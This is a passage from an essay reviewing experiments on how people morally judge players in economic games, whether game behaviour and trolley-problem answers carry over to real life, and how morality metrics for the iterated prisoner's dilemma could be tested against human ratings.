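However, the adults judged people who turned down a request, while the infants saw characters actively mistreat a wrongdoer. An adult might think well of someone who covers a lazy colleague's shift and still enjoy seeing a bully get bullied.

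## How people judge players in one-off games

In the reputation experiments, observers judged a donor partly by what they knew of the recipient's past. When strangers play a game only once, observers have no past to consider, but they still judge how the players behave. Researchers have measured these judgements by asking people to rate the players, letting them pay to punish a player, and paying them to guess what others approve of. The three methods sometimes give different results.

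### Rating a free rider

In *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas*, Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues (2010) asked 538 Nottingham students to judge a player in a public goods game, where each player decides how much to put into a project that benefits the whole group. The group is two people, A and B, who control 20 tokens each. A token is worth £1 to a player who keeps it. In the project it is worth £1.50, split equally, so the contributor and the other player get 75p each.

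If the players could contribute only everything or nothing, this would be a prisoner's dilemma. They would get £30 each if both contributed and £20 each if neither did. A lone contributor would get £15 and the other player £35.

B always contributes nothing, which economists call free riding. The students rated B's morality from −50 (extremely bad) to +50 (extremely good), once for each of five possible contributions by A. They had no stake in the game, so these were third-party judgements.

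Each student saw one of four versions. In two of them A and B chose at the same time, and in the other two B saw A's contribution before choosing. The wording also varied. In the "give" wording, each player receives 20 tokens and decides how many to contribute. In the "take" wording, the project starts with 40 tokens and each player may withdraw up to 20. The possible incomes are the same under both wordings.

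Cubitt and colleagues plot the average ratings but don't list them, so the table gives estimates for women calculated from their regressions. Men's ratings were about 2 points lower when the players chose at the same time and 1 point lower otherwise, and both differences could easily be due to chance.

| A's contribution | Same time, "give" | Same time, "take" | B sees A's choice, "give" | B sees A's choice, "take" |
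|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 tokens | −8 | −2 | +7 | +8 |
| 5 tokens | −17 | −9 | −20 | −11 |
| 10 tokens | −19 | −11 | −28 | −18 |
| 15 tokens | −21 | −13 | −33 | −24 |
| 20 tokens | −24 | −15 | −38 | −29 |

B keeps as much as he can in all 20 cases. On average, the students condemned him for it unless he had seen A contribute nothing, a case Cubitt and colleagues call "ratting on a rat". There they mildly approved of him, which is not far from the neutral verdict that Yamamoto and colleagues' participants gave on refusing a bad recipient. Under the "give" wording, B's rating was 27 points lower if he had seen A contribute just 5 tokens than if he had seen A contribute nothing.

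One weakness of the design is that each student rated all five cases in order of increasing contribution by A, which may have encouraged some of them to lower their rating at every step. The order doesn't explain the difference between −8 and +7 in the first row, since different students gave those ratings and everyone rated the case with no contribution first.

### What a metric would need to know

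In the first row, under the "give" wording, both players contribute nothing and both get £20, whether or not B sees A's choice. The cooperation matrix has a zero for how each treated the other in both versions, so a metric that uses only this matrix must give B the same score in both. But the students rated him −8 in one and +7 in the other. Any single score is at least 7 points out for one of the versions, and it can't match the sign of both ratings.

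So the cooperation rate, the good-partner rating, eigenjesus and eigenmoses cannot match these ratings, and neither can any other metric computed only from counts of cooperation. Adding the payoffs would not help, because they are also the same in both versions.

Scores that use the other player's previous move do better. If we treat the choice that B saw as A's previous move, then B, who contributes nothing in both cases, matches A when A contributes nothing and fails to match A when A contributes everything. Molnar and colleagues' reciprocity score therefore ranks the two cases as the students did, and so does Tennant and colleagues' norm penalty, although it can never be positive. But when A and B choose at the same time, there is no previous move for these scores to use. The students condemned B in that version too, and more strongly the more A had contributed.

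If people judged the players in an iterated prisoner's dilemma as these students judged B, they might condemn always defect for exploiting tit-for-tat in round 1 and mildly approve when tit-for-tat retaliates in round 2. By round 3, each player is defecting against someone who has just defected. An observer who judged each move only by the other player's previous move would have to approve of both, even though always defect defected first. Most people would probably remember who defected first, but we can't test this with the students' ratings, because A and B met only once.

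### Blame for what B did not know

When A and B chose at the same time, 47% of the students who read the "give" wording, and 53% of those who read "take", gave B the same rating whatever A contributed. This fits the principle that we shouldn't condemn people for things they neither know about nor control. But 39% of the "give" group and 30% of the "take" group condemned B more strongly as A's contribution rose, although B couldn't have known what it was. When B did see A's choice, hardly anyone rated B the same regardless of A's contribution, and large majorities condemned B more as A contributed more.

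The averages in the table don't show this disagreement. Under the "give" wording with simultaneous choices, women whose rating didn't depend on A's contribution put B at about −16. Women who condemned B more as A contributed more rated him about 0 if A contributed nothing and −36 if A contributed everything. The average of −24 when A contributed everything describes neither group well. A metric could fit the averages well and still fail to match most people's ratings. The plain cooperation rate, which depends only on B's own moves, would fit the first group's ratings well in this version of the game.

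Cubitt and colleagues discuss whether the second group's ratings are defensible. They cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's example of a driver who neglects to check his brakes. If a child runs into the road and he kills her, he will blame himself far more than if no child appears, though his negligence is the same. Philosophers call this moral luck. By analogy, it is B's bad luck if his partner turns out to be generous, because he has then exploited someone. An earlier version of the paper, *Moral Judgments in Social Dilemmas* (Cubitt, Drouvelis and colleagues, 2009), also includes the example of a gunman who fires at random along a street and happens to kill the president. We would hold him responsible for the death even if he hadn't meant to kill anyone, because it was a foreseeable result of shooting.

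These examples make the second group's view understandable, but I don't think they are decisive, because B runs the same risk of exploiting a generous partner in all five cases. Someone who thinks this risk is what makes free riding wrong has a reason to rate B equally low in each.

The students in the second group may have been expressing anger rather than applying a principle, because a result of £35 for B and £15 for A may make people angrier than £20 each. Cubitt and colleagues think emotions explain their results somewhat more easily than reasoning does, but they did not design the experiment to decide between the two explanations.

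### Giving and taking

The students were harsher on B when he failed to give than when he took. The difference was between 6 and 10 points in nine of the ten comparisons in the table, and 1 point in the tenth, where B had seen A contribute nothing. The payoffs, contributions and order of play are identical under both wordings, so no metric computed only from these can match both sets of ratings. To do so, a metric would also have to take account of the wording.

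Whether this counts against a metric depends on whether the two descriptions differ morally. Cubitt and colleagues suggest they might. In the "give" wording, someone has handed B 20 tokens, and the students may have blamed B for not sharing a gift. In the "take" wording, the tokens start in the project, and the players may seem to be fending for themselves. Who owned what at the start often matters in ordinary disputes, but a payoff table leaves it out.

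But Cubitt and colleagues had expected the opposite result. They thought people would object more to B taking from a common pot than to his failing to add to it, because taking seems to impose a loss on A. Many people would also think worse of Dan for removing £20 from a kitty he shared with Ruth than for failing to put £20 in. The explanation about gifts came after the results, so it needs a separate test.

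There is a good case for calling the difference an error. In both versions B alone decides what happens to 20 tokens, and his decision has the same effect on A. Any complaint A could fairly make in one version seems to apply equally in the other. However, each student saw only one wording, so none of them knowingly gave different ratings to equivalent acts. A researcher could show people both versions, point out that the incomes are the same, and ask whether they wanted to change their ratings. If they did, a metric should probably ignore the wording. If they kept different ratings and could explain why, the game would be leaving out something morally important.

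Cubitt and colleagues attribute the wording effect in the simultaneous game largely to students whose condemnation did not rise steadily with A's contribution. The evidence for this is weak. They estimate the effect at 7.1 points among students who gave the same rating throughout and 5.8 points among those whose condemnation grew. Only the first estimate is statistically significant, but the two are too close and too uncertain to show that the groups differ.

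### Calling an option nice

The "give" and "take" wordings don't identify either choice as good. In *Do the Right Thing*, Capraro and Rand (2018) told people which choice was good, to test the effect. They recruited Americans online for a game in which one person chooses how to divide money among three people. The equal division gives everyone 13 cents. The efficient division has a higher total, with 15 cents for the chooser, 23 for the second person and 13 for the third.

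For some choosers, the instructions described the equal division as "nice" and the efficient one as not nice. For others, the descriptions were reversed. Of the choosers told that the equal division was nice, 47% chose it, compared with 6% of those told it was not.

The same 498 people also played a one-off prisoner's dilemma, in which they could keep 10 cents or hand it over so that the other player got 20. The table gives the percentage who handed over the money.

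| Division described as nice | Cooperation by those who chose the equal division | Cooperation by those who chose the efficient division |
|---|---|---|
| Equal | 49.1% | 22.7% |
| Efficient | 14.5% | 36.3% |

So choosing equality was associated with cooperation under one label and with defection under the other. The 14.5% comes from only about 14 people, and the difference in that row might be due to chance. But the pattern also appeared in several more experiments that replaced the prisoner's dilemma with a dictator game, where one person decides how much money to give another, who has no say. In one of these, the instructions called the equal division "more fair" or the efficient one "more generous", rather than calling either one "nice".

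Capraro and Rand conclude that people who cooperate want to do whatever they think is right, and don't simply prefer equal shares or a larger total. But some people may be keen to do what an experimenter seems to want, and so follow the label in one game and cooperate in the other without caring much about morality. Capraro and Rand acknowledge that they used the labels to suggest which choice was appropriate, since this was the effect they wanted to study.

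A separate group of 369 people judged which choice was morally right. When the equal division was labelled the nice one, 77% said it was right, and when the efficient division had that label, 86% chose the efficient one. The efficient division pays 51 cents in total and the equal one pays 39. A metric that rewards a higher total would therefore agree with most people only when the efficient division was labelled nice, and a metric that rewards equality would agree with most people only when the equal division was.

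These results strengthen the case against calling the moves "cooperate" and "defect" when asking people to judge the players. They don't show that people have no moral views until someone gives them a label, because the choice was a close one and people may have taken the label as a useful hint.

### Paying to punish

Labels also affect how players punish one another. In *Moral labels increase cooperation and costly punishment in a Prisoner’s Dilemma game* (Mieth, Buchner and Bell, 2021), 98 people played a series of one-off games against what seemed to be different partners, though a computer chose their partners' moves. Half the participants chose between "I cooperate" and "I cheat", and the other half between "A" and "B". After each game, participants could spend up to 9 cents to reduce their partner's money by ten times what they spent.

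Cooperators were more likely to punish a partner who had defected against them when defection was labelled "I cheat". Defectors were also more likely to punish a fellow defector, which Mieth and colleagues call hypocritical punishment. The labels had no clear effect on how often defectors punished cooperators. A second experiment with 93 people had the same results for punishment. The material payoffs were the same with and without the labels, so unequal payoffs alone can't explain the extra punishment.

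The punishers in this study were players who had just gained or lost money. Researchers can separate punishment from revenge by letting an outsider punish instead. *Collective Sanction Enforcement* (Kamei, Sharma and Walker, 2025) did this with 254 students in Newcastle and 262 in Sonipat, in northern India. Two players each had 40 points and decided at the same time whether to send 16 of them to the other, who received three times that amount. Each ended with 72 points if both sent and 40 if neither did. If only one sent, the sender ended with 24 and the other with 88.

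Outsiders started with 60 points and could spend up to 10 on punishing each player. Each point they spent took 3 from the player. Before learning the result, they decided how much to punish each player in every possible outcome. Some groups had one outsider and others had three. In some of the groups of three, the outsiders could then punish one another.

In both countries, the outsiders punished players who defected against a cooperator more often and more heavily than they punished any other players. In Newcastle, for example, they were clearly harder on these defectors than on players who defected against another defector. No defector knew what the other player would do, so the outsiders punished the same choice differently because of the other player's move. The students whose condemnation of B depended on A's unseen contribution made a similar distinction.

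Another possible explanation is that outsiders disliked being poorer than others. A defector who exploited a cooperator had 88 points, more than the outsider's 60, while one who met another defector had only 40, so such outsiders would punish only the first. Kamei and colleagues doubt that this fully explains the punishment. They think that outsiders were following a norm, partly because outsiders also punished those who had failed to punish a defector. This evidence is not conclusive, since an outsider who doesn't punish keeps more points and so is also richer than the others. In Newcastle, though, outsiders also punished those who had spent points on punishing cooperators, which is harder to explain by envy.

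Students in Newcastle each punished less when there were three outsiders than when there was one, but the three together still punished more than one alone. Students in Sonipat punished less overall than those in Newcastle, and the number of outsiders made no clear difference there.

The amount of punishment affected whether defection was profitable. Defecting against a cooperator earned a player 16 points more than cooperating, so a total of 6 punishment points, which removed 18, made it unprofitable if cooperators went unpunished. In Newcastle, when three outsiders could also punish one another, average punishment was heavy enough to turn the game into something like a stag hunt. In Sonipat, defection still earned more whatever the other player did.

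Kamei and colleagues suggest that the Indian results are related to family history. In societies where extended families once organised most of economic life, people may feel less responsible for punishing wrongs between strangers. India scores much higher than the UK on an index of such family ties, but they admit that they have no direct evidence for this explanation. Two universities are also a small basis for comparing countries, and their students may differ in many other ways.

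### Ratings, punishments and norms

The lower punishment in Sonipat also doesn't show that students there thought better of defectors. They may have condemned defectors just as strongly but felt that punishing them was someone else's job. How much people punish depends on what they think of the player, but also on what punishing costs and what it might achieve.

Punishment is also a limited measure because it can't express approval. The students in Nottingham gave B about +7 for free riding on a known free rider. An outsider who approved but could only take points away would presumably have left him alone, and so would one who had no opinion or wanted to save money.

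Experiments with the "give" and "take" wordings provide some direct evidence that ratings and punishments can differ. *Essays on framing, free riding, and punishment* (Drouvelis, 2009) reports a second experiment, in which people played a public goods game for real money and could punish one another. The wording had little effect on how much they punished a given pattern of contributions, or on the emotions they reported. But these people were players and the raters were outsiders, which could also explain the difference. The wording may matter less to someone who has just lost money than to someone reading about it.

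People's behaviour in a game is a poor guide to what they think is right. In Capraro and Rand's first experiment, about 35% of people cooperated in the prisoner's dilemma, while 81% of a separate group asked about morality said that cooperating was right.

In *Identifying social norms using coordination games* (2013), the economists Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed a method for finding out what people think the social norm is. Cubitt and colleagues describe an earlier version in which participants earn money by correctly guessing which norms other people hold. Each participant does best by giving the answer they expect from others, which makes the task a coordination game. The payment gives participants a reason to think carefully, and those who answer just to look virtuous risk earning less.

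Paying people to guess the norm also gives them a reason to keep their own opinions to themselves. Suppose a neighbour thinks that Ruth did nothing wrong when she stopped cleaning, but expects most people to blame her. He can excuse her if we ask for his own rating, but if we pay him for guessing the norm, his best answer is that she did wrong. That answer would be good evidence of what the building expects of flatmates, but poor evidence of his own view. Cubitt and colleagues wanted their students' own judgements, so they did not pay them for matching anyone else's.

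The method could also hide the kind of disagreement they found. If about half of the participants thought A's unseen contribution was irrelevant and a third thought it mattered, that third would earn more by giving the more common answer, provided they knew which it was.

Capraro and Rand report that Krupka and Weber found a correlation between how appropriate an action seems and how often people choose it. They caution that people may sometimes call an action appropriate because they want to choose it. Outsiders with no stake in the game have less reason to do this, which is an advantage of asking them to rate the players.

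## Whether findings from games carry over to life outside them

External validity is the extent to which a finding from an experiment or model holds outside it. For games, it raises two questions that may have different answers. If Dan gives half his money to a stranger in an experiment, should Ruth expect him to clean the kitchen? And if people who read the record of a game condemn the player who defected first, would they also condemn Dan for being the first to stop cleaning? The first question is about conduct, and economists have tested whether people's conduct in games matches their conduct elsewhere. The second is about moral verdicts, for which the closest well-studied case is the trolley problem, in which people decide whether to sacrifice one person to save several.

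### Why people may be kinder in a laboratory

Levitt and List (2007), in *What Do Laboratory Experiments Measuring Social Preferences Reveal about the Real World?*, describe a person who cares both about money and about doing the right thing. They write the person's total payoff from an action *a* as

*U* = *M*(*a*, *v*, *n*, *s*) + *W*(*a*, *v*).

*W* is the effect on the person's wealth and *M* is the moral cost or benefit. *v* is the stakes, *n* is the strength of any social norm against the action, and *s* is how closely other people are watching. We gave guilt a fixed size in the flatmates' game, but here it grows when someone is watching. A person can therefore be generous in a laboratory and selfish at home without any change in their values.

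Scrutiny does seem to affect how people behave. In a dictator game with $10 to divide, Hoffman and colleagues found that 22 of 48 people gave away at least $3. When even the experimenters could not tell who had given what, only 12 of 77 people did. Levitt and List note that two other teams collected data that cast doubt on this result, but List's study of sports-card dealers also suggests that scrutiny matters. In the laboratory, buyers offered a price and dealers chose what quality of card to supply. The dealers could have taken a high price for a poor card, but they gave better quality to buyers who offered more. List then sent buyers to a card show, where the dealers didn't know they were being studied. There, offering more hardly improved a card's quality if the buyer probably couldn't have it graded and was unlikely to come back. Dealers supplied high quality only when buyers could check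 it and might become regular customers.

So we shouldn't assume that people who are generous in a laboratory are simply being kind. But the dealers' behaviour at the show is roughly what we would expect from Axelrod's account of the iterated prisoner's dilemma, since they cooperated when they had future business to lose.

The evidence about stakes is less clear. When researchers raised the sum in a dictator game from $10 to $100, the median offer fell from 40% to 20% of the sum but rose from $4 to $20. Whether people became less generous therefore depends on whether we measure the share they gave or the dollar amount. Another team found no noticeable difference between games with $10 and $40.

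Levitt and List also suspect that volunteers are unusually keen to please. Some dealers who refused to join the laboratory study later dealt with List's buyers at the show without knowing who they were. These dealers were less generous than those who had agreed, but there were too few of them for the difference to be statistically significant. Other comparisons go the opposite way. Students asked to play during a class gave more than students who had volunteered, and Costa Rican chief executives were more trusting and more trustworthy than Costa Rican students.

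An experimenter also decides what people can do. If you have $10 and may only give some away or keep it all, keeping it is the meanest option. People gave little when they could also take up to $10 from the other player, presumably because keeping their own money no longer looked so bad. In another experiment, many people who shared in a dictator game would rather not have played it, and some paid to avoid it. Outside a laboratory, people can often stay away from anyone who might ask them for help.

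Most experiments are also short. Gneezy and List found that workers who received extra pay as a gift worked harder for the first few hours, but not over the following days. Considerate play during an hour-long game is therefore weak evidence of how someone will behave during a year-long lease.

### How far these doubts reach

The same arguments suggest that people will sometimes behave better outside the laboratory. Levitt and List expect a lot of altruism between relatives and close friends, whereas players in laboratory games are usually anonymous strangers who can hardly communicate. Levitt and List also accept that findings from field studies may not carry over to other settings. A card show is a real setting but a peculiar one, so its dealers should not be treated as typical of people in general.

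Ruth and Dan's flat is in some ways more like the laboratory than the card show is. Each can see whether the other has cleaned, and they will meet again tomorrow. The doubts about scrutiny are therefore strongest when we apply the games to anonymous markets, and weaker for people who live or work together. Levitt and List add that in such repeated dealings it is hard to distinguish concern for others from concern for one's reputation. We need that distinction to know whether Dan is kind, but not to predict whether he will clean.

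People may also bring habits from repeated dealings into games that experimenters intend as one-off. If so, a player who cooperates with a stranger for a single round may be protecting their reputation, even though it has no effect in the game. The evidence is mixed. One review covered 15 studies that compared playing with the same partners throughout and playing with new partners each round. People cooperated more with the same partners in six studies and more with new partners in five, while the other four found no difference.

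### Whether a generous player is generous elsewhere

The most generous people in an experiment might also be the most generous outside it, even if the group as a whole gives less there. Testing this requires following the same people across both settings, as Benz and Meier did with charitable donations. They found some correlation between what people gave in an experiment and what they gave outside it. But people who had never contributed to the charities before gave them 60% of their money in the experiment, and those who gave nothing over the next two years had given more than half. Using the experimental amounts to predict donations outside the experiment would therefore have produced large overestimates.

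Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez ran a more systematic comparison in *On the external validity of social preference games* (2019). The same participants played several games, faced several situations in the field where they could behave more or less generously, and reported how they had behaved in the past. Their choices in the games poorly explained both their behaviour in the field and their reported past behaviour. Galizzi and Navarro-Martínez also combined the results of earlier studies and found an average correlation of 0.14 between play and behaviour in the field, with 39.7% of the correlations statistically significant.

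If behaviour in games were unrelated to behaviour elsewhere, we would expect only about 5% of the correlations to be significant, so there is probably some connection, unless researchers published mainly their successes. But a correlation of 0.14 accounts for only about 2% of the variation between people. If scores are normally distributed and we pick two people at random, the one who gave more in the game will also be the more generous outside it about 54% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

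This may underestimate the connection, because one choice in a game and one good deed outside it are both unreliable measures of how generous someone is. If half the variation in each were noise, a measured correlation of 0.14 would correspond to a true one of 0.28. People can also be generous in different ways. Levitt and List point out that someone who gives money in a dictator game might volunteer their time outside it instead of giving money. Researchers could allow for both problems by adding up many choices and many kinds of help. Ruth would still learn little about a prospective flatmate from one round of the dictator game.

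### The same games in fifteen societies

Players' backgrounds can matter as much as the rules. Levitt and List describe a project in which Joseph Henrich and colleagues took one-off games to 15 small-scale communities in developing countries. The games included the ultimatum game, in which a proposer offers a responder a share of a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the responder rejects the offer. In most experiments, proposers usually offer between 25% and 50%, and responders often reject offers below 20%.

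The 15 communities played very differently, although the researchers kept the payoffs and descriptions almost identical. The Lamalera, who hunt whales in Indonesia, and the Ache of Paraguay have strong norms of sharing. They made very generous offers and rejected very few. The Hadza, who forage in Tanzania, made low offers and often rejected them. In the public goods game, the Orma of Kenya gave generously and readily compared the game to *harambee*, a collection from households for projects the community decides on, such as a school or a road.

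The Orma result is good evidence that people can bring habits from everyday life into a game, since the players recognised the similarity themselves. The explanations for the other communities are less secure, because researchers who know 15 societies well could probably find a custom to match almost any result. The study also compares societies, not individuals, so even if the Orma give generously both in games and to schools, it doesn't show which Orma player will pay most towards the next school.

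The Orma and the students in a typical experiment had the same payoff table but may have thought they were playing different games. Moral verdicts could vary in the same way. The people in Nottingham and Japan who judged free riders and unhelpful colleagues may have been applying local expectations about gifts or work. More generally, Vives and Caspar (2025), in *Rethinking Human Morality in Real Life Social Contexts*, ask whether theories of moral judgement describe how people think or only how they respond under particular experimental conditions.

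### Trolleys, mice and missing meals

In the standard trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone pulls a lever to divert it onto a side track, where it will kill one. Psychologists have asked many people whether pulling the lever is right. Dickinson (2026) notes in *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* that Bauman and colleagues (2014) and others have complained that the problem is unrealistic. Few of us will ever have to choose who dies, and people who know that nobody is in danger may treat the question as a puzzle. Dickinson replies that doctors who ration treatment, and managers who close one unit to save a company, face similar choices.

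Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets (2018), in *Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys*, built a trolley-style dilemma that students in Ghent would take to be real. The students first rated the sacrifice in ten imaginary dilemmas from "absolutely inappropriate" to "absolutely appropriate". A week or two later, 192 of them came to a laboratory one at a time and saw two cages wired to an electroshock machine. The experimenter told them that in 20 seconds the five mice in one cage would get a very painful but nonlethal shock, unless they pressed a button to shock the single mouse in the other cage instead. The machine did not actually shock any mice. Another 83 students only read a description of this situation and said what they would do.

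Students who faced the mice were more likely to press the button (84%) than those who imagined them (66%). Students who had approved more of the sacrifice in the ten dilemmas were more likely to press the imaginary button, with an odds ratio of 2.14, where 1 would mean no connection. The odds ratio for the real button was 1.35, which could easily be due to chance. Bostyn and colleagues concluded that answers to hypothetical dilemmas have little value for predicting behaviour. But students who had approved more of the sacrifice did have fewer doubts and less discomfort about their real decision.

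Evans and Brandt (2019) pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other. They tested the difference between the two odds ratios, which the original study had not done, and found that it was not significant. This is because the estimate for the real button is imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval, calculated from the published figures, runs from about 0.7 to 2.7, which includes both no connection and a stronger connection than the one for the imaginary button. In *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* (2019), Bostyn and Roets accept that their study was much too small for this comparison. They still maintain that the group with real mice was large enough to detect a connection as strong as the one for the imaginary button, but the width of the interval makes that hard to believe.

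It is also unclear how real the choice felt to the students. On average, they were 55% sure that the mice would not get a shock, though only 12 were certain. Leaving out the most sceptical students did not change the results. Most students said they felt very uncomfortable, which suggests they took the risk seriously.

Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019) found the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment about children in a Ugandan orphanage. People could click a switch so that one child, rather than five, lost a meal.

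| Who made the choice | Sacrificed one when imagining the choice | Sacrificed one when it was real |
|---|---|---|
| Students in Ghent (mice) | 66% | 84% |
| British participants (meals) | 91% | 80% |
| Chinese participants (meals) | 73% | 49% |

Bostyn and Roets reply that the children were far away and would not have had these meals without the experiment, so losing one was different from getting a shock. They may be right, but then we can't predict in which direction a real choice will differ from an imaginary one until we know what kind of harm is involved.

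### Verdicts and actions

Colman and colleagues' most important objection is that Bostyn and colleagues never asked anyone for a moral verdict on the choice about the mice. A student might press the button while thinking it wrong, or leave it alone while thinking it permissible. The study therefore compares what people approve of in imaginary cases with what they do in a real one. Testing a morality metric instead requires comparing verdicts on simplified cases with verdicts on real ones.

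In one experiment by Colman and colleagues, the victims were quiz contestants who could lose their winnings, and people judged the real case differently from the hypothetical one. In another, people judged two real ways of saving five children's meals. They more often thought it permissible to click a switch than to drag a photograph of a sixth child into the way. Earlier research had found the same difference with imaginary trolleys, where people more often accept diverting a trolley with a switch than pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. So people's verdicts on a single case changed when it became real, but the difference between the two kinds of case remained. There was, however, no significant difference in how often people actually clicked the switch or dragged the photograph.

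Recent studies have found a stronger connection between hypothetical and real choices than the mouse experiment did. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, Bostyn and new colleagues report two studies in which 794 participants chose between letting two people get a painful electric shock and giving it to a third person instead. The shocks were real this time. Answers to hypothetical dilemmas "moderately" predicted these choices, according to the paper, but Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

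Dickinson invited back 301 people who had answered trolley problems online four or five years earlier. This time they chose which of two tracks a trolley would take, destroying the $1 bonuses of other participants on that track. Their old answers still predicted their choices. The connection lasted impressively long, but the new task also used trolleys and levers, and people may find it easier to be consistent when two problems look alike. The stakes were also only a dollar per person, which is closer to most economic games than to life and death.

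### What a failure to carry over would show

A weak correlation is a serious failure if we want to use a game to predict how a particular person will behave, or to call someone moral based on a score from a few rounds with a stranger. But researchers can also use simplified cases to find out which considerations affect people's judgement. Conway, in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium*, argues that trolley problems can't show whether ordinary people are utilitarians but can help us study how they reach moral judgements. Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, similarly defend trolley problems as a way to learn why the same people judge two cases differently.

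Suppose people excuse a player who defects in retaliation, but blame Ruth for leaving the floor of their flat dirty after Dan stopped cleaning. They may blame her because a baby crawls on that floor, so their answers wouldn't show that they were wrong about the game or that retaliation is no excuse in a flat. A fairer test would describe the same flat and baby twice, with Dan stopping first in one version and Ruth in the other. If people blamed Ruth less when Dan stopped first, that would suggest that who stops cooperating first matters to them in both settings. If they blamed her equally in both versions, we would have reason to think that retaliation is an excuse only in games.

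Even a consideration that carries over may have a different weight outside the game. In the experiments with human volunteers, participants faced the same choice between one shock and two a second time, after watching the results of their first decision. About a third of them switched, mainly to share the pain more evenly now that some people had already suffered. Similarly, a game might correctly show that retaliation is a partial excuse, but not how much of an excuse it is outside the game, for example when there is a baby on the floor.

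## How a metric could be tested against human judgement

Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the IPD metrics with people's ratings of the players. The metrics' designers have mostly relied on their own intuitions. Molnar and colleagues say that their four metrics draw on people's intuitive perception of "fair play" and "goodness", but they didn't measure that perception.

Other researchers have begun to use such scores anyway. Singh, Radhakrishna and Gulwani (2025), in *Collaboration and Conflict between Humans and Language Models*, include the good-partner rating, eigenjesus and eigenmoses among their measures of how language models play the IPD. The ten people in their study played the game but didn't judge anyone. *When Ethics and Payoffs Diverge* (2025) defines an AI agent's "morality score" in the prisoner's dilemma as its cooperation rate, and separately measures how often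 the agent copies the other player's last move. Retaliation therefore lowers an agent's morality score, whereas it can raise a player's eigenmoses score. A test with human raters could show which score is closer to how people judge.

### Predicting judgements and correcting them

If a metric is meant to predict people's judgements, disagreement with those judgements counts against it. Singer-Clark meant his formulas to represent different moral views, so a fair test would compare each formula's scores with the ratings of people who hold the matching view.

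Someone might instead offer a metric to correct people's judgements, as a kitchen scale corrects our guesses about weight. We have other ways to check a scale, but we can check a moral metric only against our own judgement. It should therefore at least agree with the verdicts we are most sure of. If it rated always defecting above always cooperating, hardly anyone would trust it on harder cases.

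The philosopher John Rawls called the method behind this "reflective equilibrium". We start with a principle and our judgements about particular cases. When they conflict, we revise whichever we are less sure of, and continue until they fit together. For example, someone who believes that every defection is equally wrong may give up this principle on realizing that it makes a victim's retaliation as wrong as the original betrayal. Someone else may withdraw a harsher rating in one of the "give" and "take" games after learning that the two games have the same payoffs.

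When Aaronson first planned his simulation, he wondered whether the scores would match his intuitions and, if they didn't, whether he would change the metric or the intuitions. He also writes that eigenmorality tries to capture a reflective equilibrium in our moral judgements. This uses the term loosely, because the calculation adjusts the players' scores to one another until they stop changing, without using anyone's judgement about a case.

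To test whether a metric predicts human judgement, researchers should collect ratings from people who have never heard of it. To test whether it can correct human judgement, they could then show the same people the metric's verdict and the reason for it, and ask if they want to change their answers. Some people will defer to any formula that sounds authoritative, so another group should be shown an equally good argument for the opposite verdict. If both groups move equally far towards the verdict they are shown, their changes of mind are not evidence for the metric.

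### Plato's objection

The novelist and philosopher Rebecca Newberger Goldstein raises a deeper problem in *Plato at the Googleplex* (2014), in which Plato visits Google in present-day America. In Aaronson's retelling, a programmer called Marcus tells Plato that PageRank has solved the *Republic*'s problem of how to define justice. Millions of people could give their moral judgements on every question and also judge one another's judgements. The most reliable judgements would be those that the most reliable people consider reliable. Plato's questions lead Marcus to see that PageRank has several versions, and that choosing one for this purpose is already a moral choice. The method therefore can't be the ultimate basis of morality.

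The objection applies both to Marcus's proposal to rank opinions and to Aaronson's proposal to rank people by how they treat one another. The choice between eigenjesus and eigenmoses, for instance, depends on whether it can be wrong to be kind to bad people, and we can't settle that by computing an eigenvector.

Aaronson accepts the objection but thinks a moral metric could still be useful. Google's engineers also need some prior idea of which pages are important, both to design their ranking and to evaluate it. The ranking therefore can't be the ultimate basis of importance, but people still find it useful every day.

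This is a good reply to the claim that a metric is worthless unless it can justify itself. But search engineers have plenty of evidence from outside the formula, because people who search the web can usually tell whether they have found what they wanted. The designer of a morality metric has no such evidence until somebody asks people for their moral judgements.

Asking people for their moral judgements still requires moral choices, because the researcher must decide whose verdicts to collect and how to combine them. But it makes those choices easier to see and to vary. In *The Machinery of Moral Progress*, an interview in The Humanist, Goldstein says that philosophy makes our beliefs more coherent and exposes our moral inconsistencies. A metric could help with that even if it has no authority of its own, because people who reject one of its scores have to work out why.

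### How researchers tested fairness formulas

Researchers in machine learning have run a test of this kind on formulas for fairness. Courts and hospitals use algorithms to predict who will commit another crime or develop a disease, and there are many definitions of when such an algorithm treats two groups equally. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, asked which of four definitions best matches what ordinary people consider fair.

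The simplest, demographic parity, requires an algorithm to give the same share of each group a positive prediction, such as "will reoffend". It doesn't depend on whether the predictions are correct. The other three compare how often the algorithm is wrong about each group. One covers everyone in the group, another only the people the algorithm flagged, and the third only the people it should have flagged.

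Each participant saw up to 20 pairs of imaginary algorithms. For each pair, they saw what both algorithms had predicted for the same ten people, what had happened to those people, and their race and gender. Participants chose the algorithm they thought was more discriminatory and explained why. A program used their earlier answers to select the next pair from 9,262 possible pairs, choosing the one that would best separate the remaining definitions. In simulations, identifying which definition someone was following took about 20 pairs chosen this way, compared with at least 600 chosen at random.

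A hundred people judged algorithms that predicted crime, and a hundred judged algorithms that predicted skin cancer. The table gives the percentage whose choices fitted a definition with a likelihood above 80%.

| Prediction | Demographic parity | One of the other three | None |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crime | 80% | 6% | 14% |
| Skin cancer | 73% | 3% | 24% |

Srivastava and colleagues preregistered their predictions that most people would favour equal rates of false positives or false negatives for crime, and equal accuracy for cancer. Both predictions were wrong, which makes it less likely that they designed the test to get the answer they wanted.

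People may have followed demographic parity only because it is the easiest definition to apply, as it doesn't require looking at what really happened. To check this, the researchers built a screen that calculated the figures for all four definitions. With this help, 17 out of 20 people still fitted demographic parity for crime, but only 9 out of 20 did for cancer. Srivastava and colleagues say that most participants followed demographic parity even with this help, but that is true only for crime. For cancer, the effort of applying the other definitions may explain part of the original result.

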